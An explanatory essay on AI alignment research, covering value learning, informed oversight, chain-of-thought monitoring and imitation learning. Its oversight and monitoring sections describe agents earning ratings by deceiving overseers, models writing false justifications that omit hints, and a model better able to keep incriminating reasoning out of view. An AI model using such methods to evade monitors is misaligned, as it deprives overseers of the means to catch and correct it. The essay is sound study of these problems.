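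A system could try to learn people's biases from data along with their values. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrators who moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were optimal. Others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. The researchers also made a noisy version of each, for a total of twelve. A neural network represented how the demonstrator planned. The researchers then computed the optimal policy for each inferred reward function and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrators' moves after the walls had changed.

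| How the method modelled planning | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Reward earned, average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, assuming optimal choice | 25.7% | 98.1% | 71.9% |
| Network trained on optimal choices | 61.3% | 87.3% | 67.0% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann choices | 59.8% | 73.9% | 79.7% |
| Network trained on 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
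| Network started near optimal, then trained together with the rewards | 63.6% | 88.5% | 86.4% |
| Network trained together with the rewards from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The last row is the clearest experimental support for Christiano's argument. The method that predicted best, for this demonstrator and for each of the others, inferred practically worthless rewards, because it could use any combination of planning and reward that matched the behaviour. (Several moves are often equally good in these grids, which keeps all the prediction scores down.) Of the two methods that learned biases successfully, one received the true rewards for 7,000 tasks, so that it could learn what the demonstrator was getting wrong, and the other started from the assumption that demonstrators are nearly rational. Even so, the researchers concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than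 the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network. Better networks could reduce that loss, but known rewards or an assumption about rationality would still be needed.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person can reveal more about her goals than a perfectly rational one, as long as the learner has a correct model of her bias. For example, if two rewards lie on either side of a dangerous hole, a rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which one it is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

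### Do small errors matter?

No mistake model will be perfect, so much depends on whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found conditions under which it does, but they also proved that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. In the proof, the person's bias falls on exactly the actions that the learner happens to observe, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

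The main condition for the encouraging result is strong log-concavity. Roughly, if making an option more rewarding has made a person less inclined towards its rival, making it even more rewarding will not reverse that effect. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. When the condition holds, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/*c* times the error in the model. Here *c* measures how strongly the condition holds, and the model's error is averaged over the states the person visits. Hong and colleagues point out that a simple navigation problem can violate the condition.

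In the test with real people, ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, and many crashed before reaching the pad because they failed to allow for gravity. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers changed its model of the players from near-perfect piloting towards the way people really flew.

This does not contradict Christiano. The model that improved was a model of how people fly given where they are trying to land. The researchers could build it because they knew where the pad was and could therefore see that a crash short of it was an error. Nobody has equivalent knowledge of what a person is trying to achieve over a whole life.

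Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. In 2022 they had presumed that a learner with nearly the right discount factor would find a reward function close to the true one, but they now prove that the distance can be at least 0.5 however small the error in the discount factor is. The same is true of errors about how actions affect the environment, and both results cover all the standard models of choice.

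The cause is a reward that cancels itself out. Suppose a learner infers that a commuter gains 950 points for entering a café and loses 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If one step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, the later penalty is worth 950 points when she enters, so the two cancel. These extra rewards affect none of her decisions, so no behaviour can rule them out. But if the correct factor is 0.96, the penalty is worth 960, and she loses 10 points on every visit. If the things she really cares about are worth 1 or 2 points each, a machine that maximised this reward function would give up almost anything she cares about to keep her out of the café. Larger rewards and penalties would make the discrepancy larger. Estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal, so an error of only 0.01 would be remarkably small.

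Skalse and Abate also showed that tiny errors in the record of a person's behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. Someone who slightly prefers tea might choose it 50.1% of the time, and someone who slightly prefers coffee might choose tea 49.9% of the time, so an error of 0.2 percentage points could lead a system to bring the wrong drink. That could matter to the person, because a nearly even split can come from someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly, and the noisy-choice model does not distinguish that person from someone who hardly cares.

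The two groups disagree partly about measurement. Hong and colleagues compared reward functions by the distance between the numbers that define them. Skalse and Abate object that two functions whose rewards are all small can be very close by this measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues assumed a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists. Hong and colleagues acknowledged both limitations.

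The more important difference is how much the learner knew at the start. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, it had to find a single number, such as the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, including those with absurd penalties for leaving cafés. They accept that a designer might avoid some of their results by excluding such functions in advance, as long as she doesn't exclude the true one. An engineer can do this for a spacecraft, but to do it for human values in general, she would already have to know a great deal about those values.

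### Can designers avoid the problem?

Christiano agrees that simple mistake models work in sufficiently narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally. A system can use such a model to learn to drive from one place to another. He doubts that it could learn to design a city, run a company or set good policies this way, because the consequences of these decisions spread well beyond any simple domain. The success of simple models in narrow domains therefore supports narrow value learning, but it doesn't answer the objection to ambitious value learning.

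Some commenters on his essay proposed less ambitious goals. One suggested that, when a person's preferences are unclear, the system should protect her ability to act for herself, even if it satisfies fewer of her preferences. Another thought that designers might need to understand only the values and mistakes that bear on catastrophic actions. A system could then be safe without knowing whether someone would like a new city to resemble New York or Jakarta. These are reasonable aims for a cautious designer, but they give up the goal of a utility function that a machine could safely maximise, and someone still has to define catastrophe and a person's ability to act for herself.

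Wei Dai's proposal keeps the ambitious goal and works in two stages. The system first learns only how a person would like to live while she works out her values. She might want a safe and supportive place to think, talk to other people and get help from an AI system that does not otherwise try to influence her. The system then predicts the lives she could lead under those conditions and learns her utility function from them alone. It ignores what she does when she is tired, frightened or influenced by advertising.

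Shah replied that this was still a mistake model, one that treats everything people do as possibly mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this model was better than most and possibly good enough, but that it could be wrong. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation when they might be better off letting an AI system argue with them about what they care about. Dai doubted that the description fit, because he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go. He wanted freedom from manipulation only because he did not know how to let an AI system change his mind safely. Shah agreed that the system would then fail to infer the true utility function, though it might come close enough for a great future.

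Dai's remark strengthens Shah's interpretation, since it identifies a case in which the exempted statements are wrong. But the proposal has the advantage of replacing a catalogue of thousands of biases with one assumption that people can examine and argue about. Everything else then depends on that assumption. If a woman designs a period of reflection in which she hears only from people who already agree with her, every later inference will be affected by that error.

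A more practical reply is to use language models, which have learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people regret, excuse and criticise what they and others have done. A designer could describe the student's evenings to such a model and ask whether most people would regard the videos as a mistake. This would probably work well for procrastination, the planning fallacy and other familiar failings, and engineers would not have to list them.

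But a model that reports what people regard as mistakes is predicting human judgements, and Christiano's argument applies to judgements as it does to actions. Even a perfectly accurate model would reproduce people's wrong beliefs about what counts as a mistake. A model trained on the medical writing of 1800 would have classed a patient's refusal to be bled as a mistake. To improve on the judgement of its time, the system would need an account of how that judgement goes wrong. Where people disagree about whether something is a mistake, it would also need a rule for choosing whose judgement to use. Asking a language model is a good way to bring a system up to the level of common human wisdom, which would be valuable, but ambitious value learning aims to exceed that level.

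Shah later lost faith in the original plan, telling Filan he was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and then maximising it perfectly would not work on its own. He still expected useful systems to infer what people want, but as one part of helping them. Asked to design a city, such a system might read about urban planning, survey the future residents and regularly bring its user a draft. She could object to part of the plan, and the system could explain its reasons or change it. Her corrections would greatly reduce the need for a model of her mistakes, as long as she could tell a good plan from a bad one.

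## Can a smarter overseer reliably judge what a system does?

Direct supervision depends on the same ability to tell good from bad. Christiano assumed that the overseer H is smarter than the agent A, but that is not quite enough. H must also know everything A knows that is relevant to how good A's action is, a condition called informed oversight. When that condition holds, along with a few milder ones, A gets the best ratings by doing what is good, as far as A can tell.

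### Why ratings work in the ideal case

Let *U*(*a*) be how good an action *a* really is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither party knows this number, so each estimates it from the information it has, $I_A$ for the agent and $I_H$ for the overseer. H's rating is its best estimate, $r(a) = \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid I_H]$. A has to choose before it sees the rating, but it can forecast it:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(a) \mid I_A] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid I_H] \;\big|\; I_A\big]$$

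$$= \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid I_A]$$

The first line substitutes the definition of the rating. The second applies the law of iterated expectations, a standard result in probability. Under this law, if someone has all your information and more, your best forecast of their estimate is your own estimate. So the rating A expects for an action equals the goodness A expects from it, and an agent that maximises expected rating also maximises expected goodness.

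Suppose A is considering a drug for a patient. Both A and H know her history, but only H will see the result of a blood test. A thinks the test has a 70% chance of being favourable. H will put the drug's chance of success at 0.9 if it is and 0.2 if it isn't. A therefore expects a rating of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, which is also A's estimate of the drug's chance of success.

The derivation needs four assumptions:

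- A and H share a prior, which means that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same evidence.
- H has all of A's information about the action, and possibly more.
- H reasons correctly from its information, reports its estimate honestly and has the right idea of what is good.
- A aims only at a high expected rating, and can affect the rating only through its choice of action (not by altering the record, for example).

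H doesn't have to be right about every action. Its mistakes don't distort A's incentives as long as A can't predict them. If A can predict that H will overrate expensive drugs, it can raise its ratings by prescribing them, and the equality fails. A smarter overseer is more likely to reason correctly and makes fewer predictable mistakes for A to exploit, but being smarter doesn't give it the information that A has.

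### The copied picture

Christiano's example is an agent, A, that has to draw a picture where originality matters a great deal. A modifies an existing picture, which requires looking at only that one, but the overseer, H, may have to compare the result with every picture in existence to find out that it is a copy. H sees only the drawing, so it lacks the information A has from carrying out the computation that produced it.

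Some made-up numbers show how large H's disadvantage can be. Suppose H gives A's honest original work 0.6, a copy that passes for an original 0.9, and a copy that H recognises 0.1. If H recognises copies with probability *p*, A can expect

$$0.9(1-p) + 0.1p = 0.9 - 0.8p$$

from copying. This is more than 0.6 whenever *p* is below 0.375, so copying pays unless H catches more than three copies in eight. If A can copy from a library of a million pictures and H has time to check 10,000 of them at random, *p* is 1% and copying earns 0.892 on average. An overseer that worked ten times as fast would catch 10% of copies, and A would still do better by copying.

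H could become suspicious and give every polished picture less than 0.6 unless it could establish where the picture came from. Copying would then no longer be worthwhile, but neither would producing a superb original, since H can't tell the two apart.

In some cases no realistic increase in H's abilities would help. A one-way function turns one string into another and is easy to run but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a string counts as good if the function produces it from an input that begins with 111. A can choose such an input and run the function, but H cannot tell the resulting string from a random one. A can solve this by giving H the input, which H can quickly check. Now suppose a string is good if no short input beginning with 111 produces it. A can pick a random string, which will almost certainly qualify, but it has no proof to give H. The claim that a picture is original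 is of this second kind, because a picture is original only if no earlier picture served as its model.

Christiano later gave an example that may seem more serious than plagiarism, in which an agent, A, defends a computer system against attackers. The overseer, H, may see every bit that crosses the network and still not know which bits will cause trouble. If H gives high ratings whenever the computer system appears safe, A can earn them by making it safe or by only making it look safe.

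A less capable agent can still know things that H does not, because training adjusts its parameters over a vast amount of experience and it may absorb regularities that H has never worked out. Christiano also pointed out, in discussing what he called adequate oversight, that a less capable agent can find an argument H has not considered. For example, a junior lawyer may find a precedent that the senior partner has never read. If that precedent defeats their case, the partner's approval of the junior's plan is little evidence that the plan is good, even though she is the better lawyer.

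One commenter asked why H could not simply give a low rating to anything it did not understand. Christiano answered that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an agent that avoided them all would lose out to less cautious competitors. There is also no clean line between actions H understands and actions it does not, because almost any action has some consequences H understands and some it does not. The commenter then suggested that H ask how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of the action itself. But H usually knows why its own ideas should work, whereas A's proposals come from a long search for whatever H will rate highly, which can turn up actions that merely look good.

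### Showing H how A decided

The obvious remedy is transparency, which means letting H see how A arrived at its action. Shah considers the gap in information the strongest argument that a solution to alignment must include transparency. This can be easy if A uses an attention mechanism, a component that selects which inputs to draw on, because the designers can tell H which painting it selected. It is much harder if A memorised the painting during training, because the memory is spread across the numerical weights of a neural network and H would need new techniques to recover it.

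Christiano hoped that transparency would also protect H from its own blind spots. If A chose an action because it exploits one of H's biases, and H can see that this was the reason, a smarter H should be able to correct for the bias. A commenter pointed out that A might be thinking about something unrelated that happens to trigger a flaw in H's judgement. Training would reward that line of thought and so make it more common, although A never intended to mislead anyone. H could read all of A's thoughts and find no plan to mislead. Another participant proposed that H inspect the sequence of models that training produces, find the point where training began to reward triggering the flaw, and retrain from just before it. This relies on training to change the model gradually and on H to recognise the problem. The participant called the question of how H would recognise it "the hard part".

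Designers could also train A to explain itself. The agent in the example would submit a picture with a list of similarities to pictures it saw in training. Christiano predicted that this would be hard to learn, because there are so many possible explanations and a good one is hard to define. A more serious difficulty is that A is trained to get a high rating, and an honest explanation will sometimes lower it.

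A bonus for informative explanations looks like the natural solution. Suppose H adds a bonus whenever A reveals something about the picture that H would not have found out. With the same numbers as before and a 1% chance of detection, A's average reward would be:

| What A does | No bonus | Bonus of 0.3 | Bonus of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws an original, with nothing to reveal | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
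| Copies and keeps quiet | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Copies and admits it | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

A small bonus for confessing leaves silent copying as the best policy, while a bonus large enough to induce a confession gives the system a reason to copy so that it can confess. Honest, original work is not the best policy at any size of bonus. H cannot fix this by also rewarding the statement "I started from a blank page", because a system that copied could make the same statement and H could not check it.

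William Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* proposed a way to avoid the conflict. H remembers every explanation and gives a bonus only for new information. It rates each action before reading that action's explanation, but using all the earlier ones. The first time A copies a picture and explains how, it gets both the 0.9 and the bonus. If A copies the same way again, H recognises the copy and gives it 0.1 and no bonus, so A does better by making an original. A has no incentive to save its methods of copying for later episodes, because it tries to maximise only the reward for the current one.

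This works only if each explanation teaches H something general. If A admits that it copied picture 418,302, H learns about only one picture in a million. An account of how A finds suitable pictures and what it changes in them would be far more useful, but harder to produce. Saunders notes other weaknesses. A gets a large reward only once for each type of explanation, so it has little to learn from. A may be able to carry out a deception before it can explain it, and until it can, nobody can detect the problem. Some deceptions may have no general explanation.

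### Penalties for what H seldom catches

Another approach is to let H miss most copies but penalize the ones it catches more heavily. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, quotes Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". H needs a method with a nonzero chance of catching forbidden actions. It then sets a penalty inversely proportional to that chance, so that any action A knows to be forbidden has a negative expected reward.

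With a 1% chance of detection, a penalty of 90 is enough. A copy then earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 90, or about −0.01 on average, while an honest original earns 0.6. If H compares each drawing with only one picture from the library of a million, the penalty has to be about 900,000.

The arithmetic holds if A understands the rules, which Saunders explicitly assumes. An agent that learns by trial and error would copy a hundred pictures on average before its first penalty, and until then copying would look like an excellent policy. Christiano lists rare events with very high stakes among the things nobody really knows how to teach a reinforcement learner.

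False alarms also discourage honest work. If H wrongly condemned one honest original in a hundred, the penalty of 90 would lower the average reward for honest work to about −0.3, and A would do better not to draw at all. A may also be unsure whether it is breaking the rule. In Saunders's example, an agent has to write a critical essay about either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. So many people have written about Shakespeare that the agent might repeat one of them by accident. It therefore picks the blog post, even though an essay on Shakespeare would be worth more.

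A fixed penalty also gives an agent that thinks it may be doing something forbidden an incentive to choose actions whose faults would be especially hard to find, since this lowers its expected penalty. To remove this incentive, H would have to know each action's chance of detection and scale the penalty to match. Saunders calls this unrealistic and suggests using a deliberately low estimate of that chance instead. This still deters known violations, but it only partly corrects the agent's excessive caution.

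### Universality

Explanations and penalties are both meant to work around the fact that A knows things H does not. In 2019 Christiano tried to state precisely what it would take for H to know them. Roughly, an overseer is universal if it knows everything that any computation of a certain complexity could know. Because A knows that the picture is a copy, an overseer that is universal with respect to A would know it too.

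To make this precise, we have to say what A believes. Asking A is not enough, because it may not answer honestly. Christiano therefore allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to a computation. For example, an observer might assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it considers strong. Or she might notice that a program's output would have been different if some number had not been prime, and conclude that the program knows the number is prime.

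He then defines what it means for H's beliefs to be better than A's. The definition refers to an observer, such as the engineer who has to decide whether to trust H. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for her expectations, $\mathbb{E}_H$ for H's and $\mathbb{E}_A$ for those she ascribes to A. H's beliefs dominate A's if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

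$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_H, \mathbb{E}_A)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_H[X] \;\big|\; \Phi(\mathbb{E}_H, \mathbb{E}_A)\big]$$

If H dominates A, the engineer sides with H whatever she learns about what the two believe. Suppose she learns that H gives a bridge a 95% chance of standing for a century, while A, which designed it, implicitly gives it 40%. Her own estimate is then 95%, because she is confident that H has already taken account of whatever lowered A's estimate. The overseer is ascription universal if it dominates every computation in the class under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs. No fixed overseer can dominate computations of unlimited complexity, so H is allowed to grow with the computation it judges and, in practice, to examine it as well.

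With such an overseer, the argument for direct supervision holds. If training has worked and A faces the kind of situation it was trained on, A picks one action over another because the first has the higher rating. H therefore believes that the first action is better. The engineer trusts H's beliefs over A's and her own, so she must believe it too. If A proposed a computer design with a hidden flaw that would let an attacker in, H would know about the flaw and give the design a lower rating.

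The conclusion describes what the engineer should expect but doesn't guarantee it. A might act on an assumption that H considers silly and turn out to be right. Christiano thinks this weaker conclusion is good enough because it would remove the reason to expect A to deceive H.

The definition leaves the word "reasonable" vague. A program that prints "yes" in answer to every question does not know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and a procedure that ascribed this belief to it would be supplying the knowledge itself. Christiano gives examples of reasonable procedures but no general rule. Armstrong objected that inferring a computation's beliefs from its outputs requires an assumption about how rational the computation is, the same problem he had found with inferring preferences from behaviour. The objection has some force, although H only needs to win against every reasonable interpretation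 of A, without identifying the correct one.

Another critic pointed out that a search during training could produce a harmful strategy. The finished agent might contain only the results of that search, like a table of answers, and an observer would not ascribe beliefs about the strategy to a table. H would then have to dominate the entire training process, not just the finished agent.

Nobody has shown that any real overseer is universal. Christiano was fairly hopeful about agents whose reasoning H could follow step by step. He worried much more about methods that training selects only because they work, with no argument for them that a person could understand. H would have to learn to trust these methods from their record of success, and then work out everything they imply. He did not think any of the practical designs he listed would achieve this without further ideas.

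### Reading a model's written reasoning

Developers have meanwhile come to rely on a much simpler kind of transparency. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik et al., 2025) recommended that developers invest in this monitoring alongside other safety methods. It also warned that the opportunity to monitor might be fragile and that some misbehaviour would escape notice.

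The chain of thought is an incomplete record of the computation. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, the text has to contain much of what produced the answer, but if it can solve the problem without writing anything, the text may leave out what mattered. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a survey of the evidence in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this in April 2025 by giving two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers and did not mention the hint.

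These figures probably overstate how unfaithful the text is. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Still, this doesn't help an overseer who needs to know about the hint but cannot see its influence in the text.

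A model that could control its chain of thought could also keep incriminating information out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading reasoning models had little ability to control theirs. Six months later, OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra, whose *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

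The same document describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The evidence that Astra could escape monitoring came largely from tests in which researchers had told it to try. OpenAI nevertheless took the trend seriously and concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. A fall in the number of flags is also less reassuring when the model is harder to monitor.

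The trend is likely to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Models that had learned to predict text more accurately were better at unwritten reasoning, as were models with certain changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but the study concluded that monitoring will become harder as developers build more intelligent systems. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of a looped Transformer, a design that runs the same layers of a network repeatedly. They were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent,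 which other companies might extend until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. In December, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its tests of models before release indicate that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

H may not judge A better even when it can read A's reasoning. Exame describes a simulation in which AISI had GPT‑6.2 Astra review records of violations by the earlier GPT‑6 Astra. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's technical report on the model does not give the number of records or explain the result. Other researchers have found cases where the chain of thought helped a monitor catch problems it would otherwise have missed. AISI warns that models from the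 same family may share blind spots.

The reviewer in this test judged less well when it had more of A's information, even though it was the newer model. An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average with more information, because it could ignore whatever did not help. Informed oversight therefore requires an overseer that can read a plausible justification for a bad action without being persuaded by it.

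## Why do imitation and inverse reinforcement learning fail even with a smarter overseer?

An overseer that struggles to judge A's work could instead demonstrate how to do it. Christiano's other two uses of H, imitation learning and IRL, both start from such demonstrations. A smarter H gives better demonstrations, but A may be unable to do what H demonstrates.

### The block tower

In Christiano's example, H stacks blocks into a tower quickly, and the tower stays up 99% of the time. A is clumsier, and its tower falls every time it stacks quickly. A could succeed by working slowly, which is what its designers would want, but H never demonstrates this. However, A can perfectly copy the 1% of attempts in which H knocks the tower over.

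A common measure of how far A's behaviour is from H's is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(A \,\|\, H) = \sum_x P_A(x) \ln \frac{P_A(x)}{P_H(x)}$$

Here *x* runs over the possible outcomes (a fast tower, a slow tower and a collapse), and $P_A$ and $P_H$ are the probabilities that A and H produce each one. If A ever produces an outcome that H never produces, the divergence is infinite. The table compares two policies for A by this measure and two others.

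| Measure | A always stacks slowly and succeeds | A always stacks quickly and fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A and H produce the same outcome | 0% | 1% |
| KL divergence (lower is more alike) | Infinite | ln 100, or about 4.6 |
| How often a judge can tell from one attempt whether A or H made it | 100% | 99.5% |

By all three measures, the policy that always fails is the better imitation. Christiano reached the same conclusion in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, about a person who succeeds 95% of the time in about 3 seconds and a robot that needs 10. Imitation is attractive because an imitator "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would be a simple way to rule out most catastrophes. An imitator that cannot match the person loses this guarantee, and here its designers would not want it, because the robot can succeed only by taking longer than the person does. A more forgiving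 measure could count a slow tower as nearly the same as a fast one. But a designer would have to know that speed matters less than whether the tower stands to choose that measure, and imitation was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study this problem in general in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*. They point out that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove the error caused by a learner's inability to do what the expert does. A humanoid robot that cannot jump high enough to dunk a basketball should learn a layup instead, even if the expert only dunks. To find such alternatives, the learner has to practise and discover which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious.

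Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, the number of trials or questions a learner needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even if the expert will value any action in any situation, because that value assumes the expert carries on afterwards. An action can therefore get a high value even if the learner lacks the skill to follow it up. The learner can avoid this exponential growth if the policies available to it always include improvements nearly as good as the best possible ones. It also helps to practise from situations the learner can reach by itself. In one experiment, a barrier stopped a simulated four-legged robot from following the expert's path through a maze, so practising along that path was of little use.

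### What a perfect tower leaves out

IRL tries to infer what the tower is for, which would let the learner work out for itself that it should slow down. But an expert who always succeeds never has to compromise. Suppose H always builds a tower that is tall, stable and finished in seconds. An observer might infer that H likes height, stability and speed, but not how much of one H would give up for another. A needs this information because it cannot have all three. It may have to choose between a tall tower that wobbles and a short one that doesn't, which H has never had to do.

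H is rational here and may have definite goals, but it is never in the situations A will face. This makes the problem different from inferring the values of irrational people.

Some IRL methods deal with uncertainty about the reward by comparing the learner with the expert under whichever candidate reward function makes the learner look worst. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use this objective. In the block tower example, suppose one candidate gives a point for a standing tower and the other for working fast. H averages 0.99 on the first and 1 on the second. If A stacks slowly with probability *q*, it falls short of H by 0.99 − *q* on the first and by *q* on the second. Minimizing the larger shortfall gives *q* = 0.495, so A would knock over about half its towers, although anyone who knew that the tower was supposed to stand would tell A to stack slowly every time.

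### The learned reward as a supervisor

Christiano considered another objection to IRL more serious. IRL learns a function that scores a transcript of A's behaviour, and the designers then train A to raise that score. This is direct supervision with a learned function in H's place, so it has the same difficulties. If A copies a picture and the function receives only the finished picture, the copy may score as well as an original. Christiano concluded that direct supervision was more promising than IRL unless someone solved this problem. He still thought IRL could be useful within direct supervision, because an agent trying to get high ratings from H has to understand what H values.

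Imitation has a similar weakness. A plausible way to train an imitator is to have a second network, called a discriminator, learn to distinguish A's work from H's while A learns to fool it. If H draws only original pictures, the discriminator should learn that copies come from A, but it may be no better than H at recognising them. Transparency can't help here, because showing the discriminator how A produced a picture would reveal that A produced it, and the discriminator is supposed to work that out from the picture alone.

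Designers could avoid the problem by defining the reward over possible worlds instead of transcripts. A would predict the world after each action it might take, and the reward function would score the prediction. A world in which the picture is a copy would score badly, and A can predict that world accurately because it would be doing the copying. The evaluation would then use all the information A has.

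This requires A to contain an explicit model of the world and use it to choose actions. The model must also represent facts such as "this picture is a copy" in a form the reward function can use. Christiano did not know whether the most effective kinds of reinforcement learning would meet these conditions. Today's language models do not obviously meet them, since developers train a single large network with no separate model of the world to attach a reward to.

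### Can H give demonstrations that A can copy?

H could easily stack the blocks slowly, but Christiano expected this kind of adjustment to be hard in general, because finding a way to do a task within A's abilities can be much harder than doing the task. To write software the way a weaker colleague could, for example, a programmer would have to know which techniques the colleague could use and which bugs he would miss. One reader suggested that A start with decisions that are very easy for H and move on to harder ones, but a task that is easy for H can still be impossible for A, as fast stacking is.

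In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes "meeting halfway", a game in which an evaluator sees a piece of work and guesses whether H or A produced it. A tries to pass for H, and H tries to pass for A while still always completing the task. In the blocks example, the evaluator might at first assume that every standing tower is H's, so A would gain by building one slowly. Once the evaluator had learned that slow towers come from A, H would gain by slowing down too, and both would end up building slow towers that stand.

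The game is safer in that A never tries to achieve anything in the world except fooling the evaluator. But it can teach A only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of the two players' abilities, meaning the tasks that both can do in the same way. If H can move only by walking and A only by crawling, A will not learn to move at all. H also has to understand the evaluator's guesses well enough to adapt to them, and the evaluator has to be able to tell success from failure. For example, the game would not stop A from copying pictures if the evaluator could not recognise copies.

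Roboticists have had some success with a related idea. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained a teacher that received the exact positions of obstacles and a student that had only a camera. They penalised the teacher for getting into situations where the student would act differently. In a drone simulation, the teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, although only the student needed the camera. The student then avoided the obstacles in 46% of flights, compared with 5% and 8% for two standard kinds of imitation. Much of the gain came from network layers that the teacher and student shared, since students with these layers succeeded in 38% of flights even when they had no influence on the teacher. In a separate task, opening a drawer with a robot arm, the student's success rate rose from 61% to 88% when the teacher took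 the student into account.

In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) object that the penalty changes the task and that its weight is hard to choose. They instead train the teacher to act only on information it shares with the student. Both projects deal with a student that sees less than its teacher, not one that is clumsier or less intelligent. Both also rely on a known reward for the task, which lets the teacher test new methods. Christiano's problem arises because nobody can write down such a reward.

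Another way to fill the gaps in H's demonstrations is to ask H questions, such as whether it would prefer a short, stable tower to a tall one that wobbles. The learner then needs a model of how H believes its statements relate to its goals, which nobody can observe directly. If H says that towers should be built quickly, it may mean that speed matters in itself, or only that a builder with H's skill has no reason to go slowly. Christiano considered this much more complex than existing IRL, which fits a simple model directly to behaviour.

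Under direct supervision, H also has to answer a question, but it is always how good A's attempt was. If A happens to build a tower slowly, H can see that the tower is better than a heap of blocks, although H would never have built it that way. H doesn't have to anticipate A's limits or state its preferences in general terms, but it does have to wait until A tries stacking slowly.

### Small students and strong teachers

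Developers often train a smaller language model, the student, on text written by a stronger one, the teacher. This process, called distillation, shows what happens when a learner imitates something more capable than itself. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on solutions to problems from a training set of 7,500 mathematics problems. The students ranged from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

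In one comparison, two teachers with 32 billion parameters wrote the solutions. One wrote long solutions, trying alternatives and going back over its steps, and the other wrote short ones. A second comparison used a teacher with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. Li and colleagues kept only problems that both teachers had solved, so wrong answers do not explain the differences. The table gives each student's average percentage score on five mathematics tests.

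| Student (parameters in billions) | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (32) | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
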